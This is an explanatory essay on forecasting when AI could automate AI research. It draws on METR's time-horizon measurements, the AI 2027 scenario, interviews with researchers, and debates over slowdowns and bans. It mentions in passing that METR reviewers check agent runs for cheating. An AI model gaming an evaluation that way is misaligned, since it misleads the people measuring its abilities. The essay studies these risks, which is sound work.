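Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote *AI 2027* with four co-authors as a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. They started from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They assumed that each doubling of that length would take less time than the last, because someone who can manage a two-month project needs few extra skills to manage a four-month one. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. They then estimated how much automated programmers would speed up the rest of AI research.

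The scenario described one plausible path, and Kokotajlo's own median at the time was a year later. By the end of 2025, he and his colleagues had pushed their forecast for fully automated programming back to around 2030 or later. After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", in a comment quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

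Chan and colleagues used a simpler method. METR's task lengths doubled about every 7 months at first and about every 3 months after 2024, and Chan and colleagues extended the faster trend. They called the result tentative and attached no probability to it.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. The medians of 2047 and 2050 are conditional on the event happening this century. They are late partly because the event requires AI to beat the best professionals in every occupation. If there were 100 occupations, and AI had an independent 97% chance of beating the best professionals in each one by some date, it would have only about a 5% chance of beating them in all 100 by then. Progress in different occupations is surely connected, so the real effect is smaller, but the panel's date still depends on the slowest occupation.

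AI could therefore complete months-long research projects in 2028 without contradicting the panel's answers. An intelligence explosion that year would be much harder to reconcile with them, because AI systems that had made decades of progress in a few years would probably not need another twenty years to master the remaining desk jobs. The typical panel member must expect either that AI research will take much longer to automate or that automating it will bring only modest gains.

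### Interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers disagree too, and their views vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

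- 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.
- 17 described much the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves.
- 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Limited compute came up in 11 interviews and limited data in 5.
- 15 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.
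- Only 2 clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while several academics saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that believers are more likely to take jobs at these companies. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots.

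The counts are weak evidence about the field beyond these 25 people. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, including some made through a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who think automated research is important were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

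Several participants said they would watch METR's task lengths. One said that if the trend holds, "then you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour task was about five doublings away.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation works:

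1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it estimates the time.
3. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
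5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has an 80% time horizon of one hour and a 50% time horizon of four hours. These horizons are based on how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could each solve one.

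A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

In an update on November 20, 2026, METR reported that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

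A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long as 27, which takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these take about nine and a half months. A year of work is about 2,000 hours and takes 6.2 doublings. The result depends heavily on whether the recent pace continues or the older one returns:

| Doubling time | A month-long task (167 hours) | A year-long task (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
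| 3.6 months | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

In the faster row, the horizon is about six months of work in mid-2028, which roughly agrees with the forecast by Chan and colleagues. Both extend the same trend, so the agreement isn't independent support.

### What a year-long task leaves out

An AI that reached the bottom right of this table would not necessarily be able to run a research programme. METR compares its tasks to work you could give a new employee or a freelancer with no knowledge of the project. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations and on familiarity with the code. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks. The automatic checks also don't measure the ability to decide what to work on.

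METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR reported that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so they may eventually close these gaps.

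In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. He compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. By this comparison, the *AI 2027* chart, which showed AI completing tasks that take several months by late 2026, was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

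OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 35% of attempts to launch one.

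If you fit a curve like METR's to those four success rates, the 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. So Naam is right that reliability on OpenAI's real tasks has improved slowly, but the length of task that agents complete half the time has grown nearly as fast as METR's trend. This is a rough calculation from four numbers. Agents may be failing many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools, which would explain why the 80% horizon has barely changed.

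Differences in expertise may explain much of the gap between 2 hours and 27 hours. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an expert under three. The forecast date therefore depends on whose time is used. If agents' horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a month of an insider's work around the spring of 2029 and a year of it in late 2030.

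### Which trend to extend

The choice between a 3.6-month and a 7-month doubling time depends on why progress sped up in 2024. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes much of the speedup to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses problems with checkable answers. Companies had been using very little compute for this stage, so they could increase it quickly. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9%. If it takes 50%, the same step makes the total five and a half times as large. The post therefore forecasts a return to 7-month doublings in 2026 or 2027.

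By November 2026 this slowdown had not happened. It could still come in 2027, or AI's help with research could offset it. The same post included a guess that AI would double the pace of research inside companies once models had a time horizon of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. METR estimated that Anthropic had already reached about that pace in October 2026. A month later, the best public models had a horizon of only 27 hours, or between three and four working days. Either this speedup is possible with horizons much shorter than six months, or METR overestimated it.

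Cotra's experience is a warning about reacting too quickly to each new measurement. In January 2026, she guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote only seven weeks later that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess. (METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact.)

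### Running out of hard tasks

METR measures the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The measurement requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but by early 2026 the best models were solving most of METR's tasks. The January version in METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, which is why it needed the harder tasks it added in November.

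Wrong task lengths can also bias the result. If some tasks labelled as ten hours really take two, the agent will solve more of the "long" tasks than it should, and the fitted success curve will fall too slowly. The curve then crosses 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the best models' horizons. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting this might cut those horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%.

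These errors affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every alternative assumption it tested, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the dates in the table by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one, whereas choosing between the two paces moves the date of the year-long task by 21 months. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not test.

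### The problem of scales

Forecasters also have to choose a scale before they can extend a trend. Suppose models have a time horizon of 3 hours one year, 9 the next and 27 the year after. The yearly gain grows from 6 hours to 18, but it is about 1.6 doublings both times. Both descriptions are correct, as with chess ratings, and Ord notes that there is often no agreement about which scale is more natural. Two observers may therefore look at the same models and disagree about whether progress is steady or explosive.

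METR has some evidence for its choice, because an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But this covers only past growth, and doesn't show that going from a month to two months is as hard as going from one hour to two. *AI 2027* assumed that the later step was easier, but it could be harder if long projects depend more on judgment.

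Whether models appear to have progressed can depend on the measure. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they were almost three years apart, and the score then improved enormously between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. During the flat years, the later stages of training made OpenAI's models much better at programming and mathematics. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured perplexity.

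Infinity on one scale can also be ordinary on another. Ord compares this to the physicist Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, in which the equations became infinite at the edge, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there. An infinite time horizon would be similar, because it would mean only perfect results on METR's kind of task, and another AI might still do the same tasks with far less compute. So a forecast that time horizons will reach infinity in a given year is not a forecast of unlimited intelligence in that year.

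### Slowdowns and bans

Extrapolations usually assume that people will keep developing AI as fast as they can, but that may change. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, though two months later METR reported that Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed. Infobae pointed out the contradiction in its headline, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026). A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so Amodei's call will affect the date only if they slow down too. There are some signs of interest. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped companies could agree on common limits.

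Governments could also force a slowdown. In the same month as Amodei's call, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the ban would make today's AI illegal. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

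Chan and colleagues suggest a less drastic rule that limits how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. If the rule held time horizons to one doubling a year, they would not reach month-long tasks until the summer of 2029, or year-long tasks until early 2033. Chan and colleagues add that governments would need ways to check that companies and other countries were complying, and that a government could misuse the rule to slow every company except one it favoured.

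In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers split over whether "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response, could work. One difficulty was that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. Some thought real enforcement would take an unacceptable amount of surveillance. Five researchers preferred rules requiring companies to report what they were doing.

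Political choices are harder to forecast than technical trends, and forecasts can influence them. If enough politicians believed that an intelligence explosion was coming in 2027, they would be more likely to prevent it. If they did, the forecast would be wrong for a reason unrelated to time horizons.

### Firm dates after METR's report

Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed by the Harvard Gazette in October 2026, was sceptical about firm timetables. A few weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic led many people who worry about AI to move their dates earlier. Besides Kokotajlo, Mother Jones quotes Cotra and Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board. Cotra thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and Christiano sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,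 on his blog thezvi, that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Most people who worry about AI still expect such extreme risks in years, not months.

These forecasters were right to revise their estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, so METR's estimate of about 2 times was a surprise. But the new dates are less independent than they appear, since they all rely on one report whose most important evidence is not public. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

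The recent record supports Zittrain and suggests that any forecast of a particular year will need revision. Kokotajlo's expected date moved later by years and then earlier again within about twenty months. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, AI research sped up several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, but the tasks AI can do are much shorter than the scenario projected.

None of this is a reason to prefer late dates. Greenblatt erred by predicting too little progress, and distrusting timetables gives a forecaster no more reason to choose 2050 than 2028. Better data would narrow the range. Cotra, despite her alarm, says the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks are a good example of such evidence, because anyone can check a forecast against new figures as they come out.
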